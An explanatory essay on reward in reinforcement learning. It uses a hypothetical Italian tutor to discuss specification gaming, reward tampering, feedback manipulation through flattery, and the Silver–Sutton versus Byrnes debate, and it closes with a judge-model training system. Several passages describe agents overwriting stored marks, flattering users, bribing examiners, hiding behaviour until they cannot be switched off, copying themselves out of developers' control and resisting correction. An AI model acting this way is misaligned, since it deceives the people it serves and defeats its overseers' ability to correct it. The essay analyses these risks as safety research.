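# Can the whole environment, human teachers included, serve as a learning agent's source of reward?

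## What does it mean for reward to come from the environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In a board game, the reward is easy to supply, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Outside games, somebody has to decide what to reward and how the machine will detect it. Some researchers now propose to base the reward on anything the agent can observe, including measurements, test results and the reactions of the people who teach it. This would greatly widen the range of things an agent could learn to do. But the agent would also be constantly acting on the sources of its own reward, which causes most of the difficulties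 with the proposal.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The standard account is Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. Time is divided into steps, each of which can be a chess move or a week. At each step the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment (everything outside the agent) and picks an action. One step later it gets a reward, always a single number, and enters a new state that its action partly caused. In the simplest version, the Markov decision process, the agent sees the whole state, meaning everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In most real settings it sees less, and what it sees is usually called an observation. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions given what it has observed, and learning consists in changing that policy.

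Suppose a school uses a tutoring program to teach an adult Italian, with one lesson a week for ten weeks and an exam at the end. The program's actions are choices about the lesson, such as whether to drill verbs or hold a conversation, and whether to correct a mistake or let it pass. Its observations are the learner's answers and messages, but not her knowledge of Italian itself. After each lesson she reports how satisfied she is, and the school's software turns her answer into a reward between 0 and 1. The software adds her exam result, scaled to between 0 and 10, to the tenth reward. Over the whole course, satisfaction and the exam can each contribute up to ten points.

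It does not follow that they count equally. A reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise a sum of rewards in which later ones usually count for less. Sutton and Barto write this sum, the return from time $t$ onwards, as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor (the textbook has "discount rate"), is a number between 0 and 1. Because chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite: a reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

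The choice of $\gamma$ affects how much the tutor's training weights exam results relative to satisfaction reports. Seen from the start of the course with $\gamma = 0.9$, a perfect exam result is worth $10 \times 0.9^9$, or about 3.9, while ten perfect satisfaction reports are worth about 6.5. At 0.99 the figures are 9.1 and 9.6. A designer who wanted the two to count equally, but set the discount factor at 0.9 without much thought, has built a tutor whose training favours a pleased learner over a successful one, even without any malfunction or cheating.

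A deeper worry is that a single reward may not be able to represent how the school weighs exam points against a miserable term. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite an analysis by Bowling and colleagues on which this holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so the school would have to decide how many exam points make up for a miserable term. It may well have no answer, but software that adds the two together will still use some exchange rate between them.

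### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto usually draw the boundary between agent and environment inside the machine or body. They count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors or a person's muscles and sense organs. The boundary depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find its task hard, just as people can know how a Rubik's cube turns and fail to solve it.

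By this rule, the computation of reward counts as outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same body or on the same computer, because the reward defines the agent's task. If a tutor could set its own reward at will, it would no longer have the task of teaching Italian.

The requirement that the reward computation lie beyond the agent's arbitrary control is a condition on how a designer sets up a learning problem. It does not establish that any particular computer is secure. Agents constantly influence their environments through their actions, so a reward computation placed in the environment is among the things those actions may affect. The word "arbitrarily" is therefore important, because the requirement rules out an agent that can change the computation at will but leaves open whether the agent could influence it indirectly through its actions.

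Whether an agent can reach its own reward indirectly depends on where it acts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) locates the problem in cases where the agent acts in the same environment that contains the reward computation. A chess program that can only make legal moves on a simulated board would ordinarily have no path to the code that scores the game. But the paper cites some versions of Super Mario in which a bug lets particular sequences of moves run arbitrary code, and a sufficiently capable agent could perhaps use this to set its score directly. The bug leaves the formal boundary unchanged but opens a hole in the physical barrier. Similarly, a tutor that can only send text to a learner may be able to affect little besides the learner, but if it also has a login to the school's systems so that it can file homework,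 it may be able to reach the marks.

Reinforcement learning theory is of limited help here. Abel and colleagues complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, so its basic terms mostly don't cover questions about the boundary between the two.

Not everyone accepts that reward belongs in the environment. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, places the interpretation of reward inside the agent. Hadi Vafaii shares his objection, and the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* supports them both. On this kind of view, the world contains exam slips and frowns but no rewards, and something in the agent has to interpret the slip as good news. There is some precedent for this in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), which separates the objective reward function, a fixed part of the problem,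 from the agent's own reward function, which the designer can choose freely.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) compares putting reward outside the agent with putting it inside. An external reward provides a single yardstick for comparing many agents. An internal reward gives up that yardstick, but whoever builds the environment no longer has to build a reward into it, and the agent may find the signal easier to interpret. Part of the disagreement over where reward comes from is surely verbal. Sutton and Barto already allow that reward may be computed inside the body, and in the designs Mathewson describes, an agent with an internal reward function still cannot directly modify it within its own lifetime. The substantive part is Goldberg's point that someone or something has to convert events into numbers. Saying that reward "comes from" the environment makes that step easy to overlook.

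### Four sources of reward

In the simplest arrangement, a programmer writes a function that computes the reward by a fixed rule. Mathewson shows how much human judgement goes into such rules. The Go program AlphaGo received a reward of 0 at every step until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Even so, its makers had to choose a rule for scoring finished positions, because the usual rule sets disagree in rare cases. The reward for Sony's agent in the racing game Gran Turismo took more work. Its designers rewarded progress around the track, but the agent learned to stay behind a fast enough opponent, where it could keep earning that reward without risking a crash. They then added a reward for overtaking.

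A person can instead rate an action before anyone knows its consequences, as when an experienced teacher reads the tutor's plan for lesson four and gives it seven out of ten. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who advocate drawing reward from the environment, call this human prejudgement. They contrast it with grounded reward, which depends on the action's consequences.

A person can also wait and then react, as when the learner sits through lesson four and reports how she found it. Sutton and Barto briefly mention a cruder example, a robot that gets a negative reward when somebody yells at it. Neither a report nor a yell is a number, so a design like this may need a judge model, which reads an event such as a user's reply and outputs a reward. People's reactions are also noisy and inconsistent, and Mathewson notes that methods that learn from human feedback often fit a model of the person's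 rewards to smooth them out.

Finally, the reward can be a quantity that an instrument or a test measures. In one of the textbook's examples, bacteria in a vat make a useful chemical, and the reward is the rate at which they produce it. For the tutor, the reward is the exam result.

These sources overlap. For example, a human marks the exam, but a program has to scale the result. The categories depend on where the verdict originates and, for human verdicts, on whether it comes before or after the consequences. A person who reacts afterwards has often just been on the receiving end of the action. The teacher who rates the plan for lesson four has had no lessons from the tutor, while the learner who reacts after that lesson has had four.

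### From the learner to the number

The reward process is everything that causally produces the reward, people included. Everitt and colleagues count in it the implemented reward function and the mechanism that feeds it data, and sometimes also a means for the user to update the function. For the tutor's exam result it looks like this:

learner → exam → marker → record → number

The learner knows some Italian, and the exam samples that knowledge with, say, forty questions and a letter. A marker reads her paper and awards a mark, which a clerk enters in the school's record. The school's software reads the record, scales the mark, adds the week's satisfaction and passes the total to the tutor. This last part of the path, which carries the number to the agent, is the reward channel. The learner's satisfaction reaches the same record by a shorter path, through a form, so both paths start with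 her.

The school cares about the outcome on the far left, a learner who can use Italian and who thinks, with reason, that the lessons were worth her time. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage that outcome, from the observed reward, which is whatever number arrives on the right. The two can differ even when the agent has done nothing to cause it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) begins with sensory errors and software bugs, which can make rewards higher or lower than they should be. A clerk who types 91 instead of 19 has the same effect. A single error like this does little harm, but a repeatable one is worse, because the agent may come to prefer the situations in which it occurs.

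### Gaming, tampering and influence

An agent can also earn a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want, even when every link of the reward process is intact. This is called specification gaming. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The designers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and collided with other boats, but still scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally. In the tutor's case, the exam always asks for one of six kinds of letter, so the tutor has the learner memorise six letters. The marker correctly gives her an excellent mark and the clerk copies it correctly, although she cannot order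 a coffee in Rome.

Reward tampering is getting a high reward by changing the reward process. If the tutor uses its login to overwrite the stored mark, it has changed the information that goes into the reward function. If it edits the software so that every mark comes out as a 10, it has changed the function. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems because a defence against one may not stop the other. In both cases, the mark no longer depends on what the learner knows.

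Suppose, lastly, that the tutor praises everything the learner writes, avoids the subjunctive and assures her that hardly anyone gets further in ten weeks. She sincerely reports that she is delighted. This is feedback influence, in which the agent changes people's feedback by changing what they believe, want or report. Everitt and colleagues count such influence as a form of tampering when the feedback trains a reward function, and they would say the same of social media algorithms if, as some suspect, these alter their users' moods to generate more likes. Their view has some merit, since the person is part of the reward process too. But the cases call for different remedies. A school can lock its database, but it can't secure a learner's opinions in the same way. With the praise, it also has no intrusion to detect, because the form, the record and the software all work as it intended.

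The problem gets harder if the school also uses her reports to keep revising its model of what a good lesson is. Designers usually separate learning a reward function from optimising it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that do both at once. A tutor trained this way would be shaping the standard while being judged by it.

The tutor need not intend to manipulate anyone for this to happen. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and it cautions against assuming that training by reward produces one. Its argument concerns methods that directly make a policy more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high reward. A tutor trained this way might only have a habit of praising, reinforced because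 good ratings followed praise. The learner's ratings would still be as inaccurate as if the tutor had meant to influence them.

However, influencing the learner cannot be wrong in itself, because a tutor's job is to change her. Suppose she resents the grammar drills in week two but sees the point of them by week eight. The tutor has changed her beliefs and thereby raised her ratings, as happened with the flattered learner, and the two cases look alike in the school's record.

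## Why do some researchers want reward to come from the whole environment?

A school could avoid some of this trouble by paying an experienced teacher to rate the tutor's lesson plans before any learner sees them. The tutor would then gain nothing from flattering the learner. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that this precaution is too limiting, because an agent trained on advance ratings can become only as good as its raters can recognise. They want agents to learn from the effects of their actions over months or years, and to draw their rewards from anything they can observe. The essay is a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, which was still forthcoming in April 2026, according to Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026). Its account of reward is little more than a page long, so much depends on how readers fill in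 the details.

### The ceiling on advance ratings

Developers usually train a language model on text that people wrote and then tune it on people's ratings. Raters usually judge the model's output before anyone knows its consequences. Silver and Sutton object that an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

To see why, write $h(a)$ for the rating an expert gives to action $a$ in advance, and $v(a)$ for how well $a$ would really turn out. Training on the ratings pushes the agent towards

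$$a_h = \arg\max_a h(a)$$

and the value it delivers is $v(a_h)$, which may fall well short of the best available, $\max_a v(a)$. Suppose the teacher gives 8 out of 10 to verb drills, 6 to a role play and 2 to a lesson in which the learner telephones a grocer in Bologna, and suppose the phone call would have taught her the most. The tutor learns to set drills. More computing power doesn't help, because it only makes the tutor better at finding what the teacher already likes.

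The teacher can recognise a good plan that she would never have thought of, so the tutor can still become a better planner than she is. Silver and Sutton's stronger claim, that agents trained in human-centred ways cannot go beyond existing human knowledge, therefore does not follow. But the agent cannot go beyond what its raters approve of in advance, which is a serious limit if experts would turn down some of the most valuable discoveries.

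Silver and Sutton's evidence that agents can get past human judgement comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases the environment provides an exact reward. In chess, for example, a position either is checkmate or isn't. Silver and Sutton note that earlier agents of this type never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. So the examples show how far an agent can go when its reward is exact, but not that it can go as far when its reward is an exam mark or a heart-rate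 reading.

The limit that a teacher's judgement places on the agent can also be useful. Having the agent maximise a measurement $m(a)$ instead is an improvement only if, among the actions that score highest, $m$ tracks the true value $v$ better than the teacher's rating $h$ did. A teacher who marks down whatever she finds strange will reject the phone call to Bologna, but she will also reject a plan to bribe the examiner, while the exam mark rewards both.

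### A world full of signals

Silver and Sutton propose grounded reward instead. They think it will be plentiful, and list cost, error rates, profit, exam results, likes, income, pain and energy consumption among many other quantities. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A science agent working on global warming could get a reward based on measured carbon dioxide.

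Such rewards only make sense for an agent that is still running when the consequences arrive. Most assistants handle a short exchange and carry little or nothing from it into the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to live in a continuous stream of experience, and one of their examples is an educational agent that follows a user's progress in a language for months or years. That agent could take steps that don't help at first, or even do some harm, for the sake of later progress. For example, it could assign grammar drills that a learner resents in week two but values by week eight, whereas a tutor trained only on the learner's reaction to each lesson would drop them.

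Learning from the environment can still include learning from people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. Similarly, a user could tell an assistant whether a cake was tasty, how tired she felt after exercising or how bad her headache is, and the assistant could use these reports to improve its recipes, fitness advice or medication recommendations. Silver and Sutton expect that assistants trained this way will ultimately serve people better than ones trained on expert ratings.

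This seems right for the cake, since someone who has eaten a slice knows nearly everything about whether it was tasty. The headache is a harder case, because an hour after taking a strong painkiller, a user knows that the pain has stopped but not what taking the drug every day would do to her. If the assistant always asks after an hour, it will learn to recommend whatever works within the hour. Even a report made after the event contains some prejudgement, because it covers only the consequences the person has noticed so far. The difference between grounded reward and prejudgement is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends heavily on when someone asks for the report.

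"Grounded" also covers more than the physical world. In another of Silver and Sutton's examples, an agent looks for stronger materials and gets its reward from measurements in a simulator. But in Sequoia's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic. By that standard, a reward from a simulator is only as well grounded as the assumptions of the people who wrote it.

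### "Reward is enough"

Silver and Sutton mention an argument that a single reward, pursued effectively enough, may be sufficient to produce broadly capable intelligence. It comes from *Reward is enough* (2021), which they wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. The reasoning is that even a simple goal takes many skills to achieve in a complex environment. A tutor rewarded only for exam results, working in a real school for years, would do better if it could explain the subjunctive, notice boredom, plan revision and predict what examiners ask. The school would not have to reward any of these skills separately.

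This hypothesis about where abilities come from doesn't specify how much experience an agent would need or which learning method would work. More importantly, it doesn't depend on any particular reward. If it is true, an agent rewarded for making paperclips would also become broadly capable. That makes a careless choice of reward more dangerous, because an agent rewarded for exam results could also learn to persuade examiners to raise its marks or to break into the school's records.

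Silver and Sutton accept that a single reward signal doesn't seem like a way to build a general assistant that users can steer. They sketch a more flexible approach and acknowledge that others may work too.

### Letting the user choose the reward

The user states a goal, such as "help me learn Spanish". A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number, the reward. For the Spanish goal, it might return the user's exam results, and for "improve my fitness", some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to collect as much of this reward as it can. Meanwhile, the user reports how satisfied she is, and the developer uses her reports to adjust how the network selects or combines the signals. The agent then keeps learning under the revised reward.

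Silver and Sutton describe this in words as an optimisation on two levels. To put it in symbols, let $x_t$ be everything the network reads at step $t$, $g$ the user's stated goal, and $r_\theta$ the reward function, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. On the lower level, the agent looks for the best policy under a given reward function:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_\theta(x_{t+1}, g)\Big]$$

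On the upper level, the user's feedback $f$ selects the parameters:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} f_t\Big]$$

The upper problem contains the lower one, because we can judge a value of $\theta$ only by seeing how an agent behaves under it.

The two-level scheme has two advantages for the school. Until now, the school has added satisfaction to the exam result by a fixed formula, so it had to decide in advance how many exam points make up for a miserable term. Under the new scheme, the upper level uses satisfaction to determine how much the exam should count, instead of adding it to the result. The scheme also needs few reports from learners, because the tutor learns mostly from measurements.

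Suppose the school tries three reward functions and trains a tutor on each. It asks learners to rate the course out of ten on the day exam results come out and again after a week in Rome. The ratings are invented.

| What the reward function counts | What the tutor learns to do | Rating on results day | Rating after Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam result | Has learners memorise six letters | 9 | 2 |
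| Minutes of conversation | Chats in easy Italian | 7 | 6 |
| Both | Some of each | 8 | 7 |

The upper level selects the exam if the school sends its questionnaire on results day, and the mixture if it waits until after the trip to Rome. The optimisation works as intended in both cases, but the outcome depends on the date of the questionnaire. If the school waits, testing one value of $\theta$ properly means training a tutor, running a ten-week course and sending people to Italy. It would probably adjust both levels at once instead, and would then judge reward functions by the behaviour of half-trained tutors.

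In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that the user's feedback can also be seen as the agent's single overall objective, with the learned reward function as a means of achieving it. This resembles the distinction that Sorg, Lewis and Singh draw between the objective reward and the agent's own. However, the footnote and the two equations may describe different agents. In the equations, the tutor maximises $r_\theta$, so satisfaction reports matter to it only if the network gives them weight. In the footnote, good reports are the agent's final objective. The reports still affect the tutor in the equations, because the upper level keeps whatever parameters lead to good ones. If some combination of signals happens to produce a tutor that flatters users, the upper level will favour that combination, even though flattery was not an objective anywhere in the system.

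### The case for safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these agents bring new risks. An agent that acts on its own for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that does not think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also see some safety benefits.

One reason is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt. A fixed system may not detect that a piece of hardware has broken or that a pandemic has changed how people live, while an agent that learns from experience could notice and adjust. It could also recognise that its behaviour was causing concern or distress, and change it.

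Silver and Sutton put more weight on correcting the reward function itself. Their example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Under the two-level scheme, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward function before paperclip production consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They add that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

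The comparison is fair, and it shows a gap in the scheme. Silver and Sutton speak of human concern in general, but the upper level of the scheme they describe takes feedback only from users. The user of a paperclip factory is its owner, who may be delighted with it, while the people with reason for concern are those living next to it. Someone would have to decide whose distress counts and collect reports of it from people who never asked for the product.

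They also suggest that the physical world may limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. A new drug still needs trials that take time, even if an AI designed it. This limit applies only where progress depends on physical trials, though. AlphaProof needed none to produce its hundred million proofs, and research on learning algorithms may not need many either. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that Silver's new company has hired Junhyuk Oh, one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and takes this as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research. Where progress does depend on physical trials, correction is slow too. If the harm done by a reward function takes two years to appear, the feedback that should correct it is delayed by two years as well.

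### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning of this sort. He works on making such agents safe, but says he has no solution and thinks theirs would fail.

Byrnes starts from the claim that a capable agent could game any reward function built from signals such as a user's step count, heart rate or exam results. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent can take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If it depends on her heart rate and sleep, the agent can force her to exercise and then drug her. An agent with five years to improve her Spanish exam result might first acquire as much money as possible, to pay for tutors and also to bribe the examiner. Byrnes invites anyone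 to write down a reward function for human well-being, and promises to explain how an agent could game it.

That is a challenge backed by examples rather than a proof, and his examples depend on what the agent can do. A tutor that can only send text cannot attach anything to a paint shaker. A more defensible claim is that for each of these reward functions, there is some level of ability and access at which gaming it earns more reward than doing what the designer wanted. This is quite plausible, but it doesn't specify how high that level is.

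Byrnes also argues that choosing cleverly among bad reward functions doesn't help. He pictures the upper level as a small learning system that sets the weights on a hundred real-world quantities and is trained by two buttons marked "good" and "bad". He says this is a guess, because the description he is working from is vague. If every setting of the weights leads to dangerous behaviour, he says, the scheme is a "100-dimensional snake pit", and it doesn't matter how well the system chooses among the settings.

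The inference is sound if all the options are intolerable. For weaker agents, not all of them are, and the choice between six memorised letters and a mixed course is well worth making. Byrnes thinks that putting a second learning algorithm inside the reward function changes how the agent games the reward but doesn't stop it from doing so. Silver and Sutton's neural network takes the user's own words as input, so it could lower the reward whenever she protests, but the agent would then presumably do best with a user who had stopped protesting.

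He therefore argues that if a person's approval or signs of distress feed into the reward, the agent can get more reward by forcing her to approve, or by changing her so that she shows less distress. The objection applies most directly to the reading in Silver and Sutton's footnote, where feedback is the overall objective. Force is the extreme case, but an agent can also win approval by being pleasant, as the tutor does when it praises everything its learner writes.

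Finally, Byrnes argues that developers will lose the ability to correct agents by trial and error. They now train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward or the environment, and try again. They could fix the racing boat that circled in a lagoon this way, for instance by adding waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects the method to work for some time and to produce impressive and profitable agents, but to fail once an agent can anticipate its developers' intervention and plan around it, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. Such an agent might hide its behavior until nobody could switch it off. Developers might catch earlier, clumsier attempts, but he fears that they would train away the visible signs and conclude that they had solved the problem. Revising the reward afterwards would also come too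 late for some actions, such as an agent copying itself to computers outside its developers' control.

Byrnes expects an agent to behave this ruthlessly because the usual reasons for expecting kindness do not apply. Most people have social drives that make them care about others for their own sake. Language models pick up many human tendencies from the human-written text they are trained to continue. An agent that learned everything from its own rewards would have neither source of kindness. It could understand that someone was in distress without having any motive to stop, so the ability to recognise distress, which Silver and Sutton count as a safety benefit, isn't enough by itself. Byrnes adds that his argument doesn't require the agent to think consciously about reward, only that its training produced callous behaviour.

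Byrnes accepts that this part of the argument has less force for a language model that has had some reinforcement learning. But Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a post by Huang and Lin on behalf of one of its investors. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. If it builds what the post describes, it will produce the kind of agent that Byrnes has in mind.

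### Replies to Byrnes

Silver had said a little more about safety on Google DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He imagines a system that aims to support human well-being and understands people's signals of distress and happiness. If it made enough paperclips to upset people, it would switch to a different combination of signals. Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes welcomes the admission but finds no solution in the rest, and he seems right about that. Silver assumes that the system already has human well-being as its goal, but the dispute is about how to give it that goal. He also assumes that people would become distressed early enough for the switch to help, and that the system wouldn't interfere with their distress signals.

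Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X in April 2025. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton questions the fear of AI, asking whether AIs can be threatening us when "They don’t even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Sutton is happy to predict future agents' abilities by reasoning about their algorithms, and that one can reason about their motives in the same way. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports a speech in Shanghai that September in which Sutton said that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it. That may be true of some, but it doesn't affect whether an agent could game a given reward function.

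Sutton may also want something different from Byrnes. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents one day. Someone with that view might not see the eventual end of human correction as a failure. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton rejects the suggestion that success at Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, would make humans irrelevant. He and Javed talk mainly about how an agent can keep learning without losing what it already knows, and they do not address Byrnes's objection. Their aim still matters for correction, because an agent that never stops learning may come to behave differently after developers test it, whereas they can freeze a language model after testing.

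A more direct challenge came from the comments under Byrnes's post. An agent that games its reward is usually a bad product as well as dangerous, because it writes papers that look right but aren't, or code that passes the tests but doesn't work. One commenter concluded that developers may have to solve reward gaming to get very capable agents, and that AI progress could stall until they do. On this view, AlphaZero is a misleading precedent because it is easy to build a board game in which the player can't cheat.

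Byrnes replied by proposing that a person hold a button that delivers the reward, and press it only when she is sure that she won't regret it. She could ask the agent to earn a billion dollars, wait until the money was in her account, make enquiries and then press the button. She wouldn't need to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from rare rewards, but Byrnes expects agents that can do this to be developed anyway. He thinks that this method could produce very useful agents without solving the underlying problem, until an agent became able to seize the button.

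The button is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense because it depends on how a person judges the consequences after they happen. Byrnes therefore accepts much of their argument about the ceiling but disagrees with them about what happens next. The commenter objected that human grading would be slow and lose most of the benefit of automation. But if the person only has to check a bank balance, most of the work is still automated.

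They still disagree about how well people can check results. The commenter thinks that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Byrnes thinks this isn't true in AI safety research, where an agent rewarded for convincing people would learn to be convincing, and where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. The hopeful view is probably right about failures that customers notice, because these cost developers money, but it is less reassuring about failures that customers don't notice or that harm other people.

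### When correction works

Silver and Sutton's form of correction should work well enough for the tutor that had its learner memorise six letters. The learner discovers in Rome that something is wrong, and her feedback is what counts. She has lost ten weeks and been embarrassed, but she can recover from both. The tutor can only send text, so it cannot stop the school from changing its reward, and a better reward function is available.

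The scheme runs into difficulty if any of these conditions is missing. If she never goes to Italy, the error stays hidden and her report of satisfaction confirms it. The science agent rewarded for lower carbon dioxide might do irreversible harm. It might find an ocean treatment that brought the level down but slowly killed the fish. The measurements would look excellent for years, and by the time anyone complained, it might be too late to restore the fish. In Byrnes's snake pit case, no better reward function is available.

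The remaining condition is that the agent doesn't resist correction. Whether it has a reason to resist depends on how the designer sets up the learning problem. If it has one, the other conditions also become less secure, because the agent does best by hiding its errors and making its changes hard to undo. For example, a tutoring agent that could foresee a change to its reward and had a login to the school's systems might keep its learners happy until results day and the records in good order, so that the school would see nothing to correct.

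## How does an event become a reward?

The environment supplies only observations, such as words on a screen. A person, a rule or a model has to score them before they can be used to train the agent. Even checkmate has to be scored. Most chess programs get +1 for delivering it, but someone building a program that lets a small child win would score the same position −1.

The choice of reward function is easy to overlook in chess because nearly everybody makes the same one. There is much more room to disagree about how to score a person's reply. Suppose the learner has to write to a landlord in Bologna. The tutor drafts the first half of the email, and she types "Fine, I'll finish it myself". A reward function that gives +1 whenever the user moves on without asking for a change would score this reply +1. One that gives −1 whenever the user ends up doing work she had asked the program to do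 would score it −1. Both scores are consistent with what she wrote. The −1 makes sense if the tutor is a writing service that has failed to deliver, but a teacher might be delighted that she wants to try the rest alone. It would also help to know whether she is proud or fed up, which she doesn't say.

### A judge model at work

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this scoring automatically while people use an agent. Its main test case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. After each action, the system waits for the "next state", which may be the user's reply, a test result, an error message or a change on the screen. A judge model reads both and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. The system can collect several scores and use the majority.

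Under its instructions for OpenClaw, the judge should vote +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It should vote −1 if the user asks for a correction, repeats the request or gets an error, and 0 if the evidence is unclear. "Fine, I'll finish it myself" fits two of these descriptions, since the user has moved on but the work was incomplete. The judge receives only the assistant's latest output and the reply, so it cannot check whether she was already losing patience. Any request for a change also counts as negative feedback. If she likes a draft but asks for a more formal version because she remembers that the landlord is elderly, the draft gets −1.

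A single vote also loses most of the information in a reply. A user who says the assistant should have checked a file first has explained what to do differently. The judge therefore also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if it does, writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the same model would now be to produce each token (a word or part of a word) at each point in its answer. It then trains the model to behave more like the hinted version even without the hint.

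For the token at position $i$, the combined loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_{\text{vote}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{vote}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}}$$

with both weights set to 1. (The paper labels the two terms GRPO and OPD, after the training methods they come from.) The vote makes the whole answer more or less likely. The hint works on individual tokens, and for a candidate token $v$ the size and direction of the push is

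$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v \mid s, h) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid s),\; -C,\; C\big)$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $h$ the hint, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model without the hint and $\pi_T$ the model with it. The weight $w_v$ is larger for tokens that the model was already likely to produce. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, its log-probability rises by about 0.7. A change from 0.01 to 0.5 is a rise of 3.9, which the clip reduces to $C$, set to 1 in the OpenClaw experiments. Without a clip, a few extreme tokens could dominate training.

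For the same reason, the system writes up to three candidate hints and picks the one that least changes which tokens the model finds most likely, measured by their overlap with its most likely tokens without the hint. This made training more stable than picking a hint at random. It presumably also makes the system less likely to pick a hint that corrects the model toward a very different answer.

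### About ten sessions with a simulated user

Wang and colleagues tested the system on users simulated by a language model, Qwen3-32B. It played a student doing school maths homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher commenting on it. A much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, served as both assistant and judge. The simulated users did not state their preferences in the first message of a session. Training counted as successful once the assistant's first response satisfied those preferences in three consecutive sessions.

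When votes and hints were combined, a single model shared by all three users reached that point in 10.3 sessions on average. The table compares this result with votes or hints alone, and with two existing tools, Mem0 and Cognee, that improve an assistant's memory or skills without retraining the model. Each figure is a mean over the three roles and five runs.

| Method | Sessions, one model shared by three users | Sessions, one model per user |
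|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

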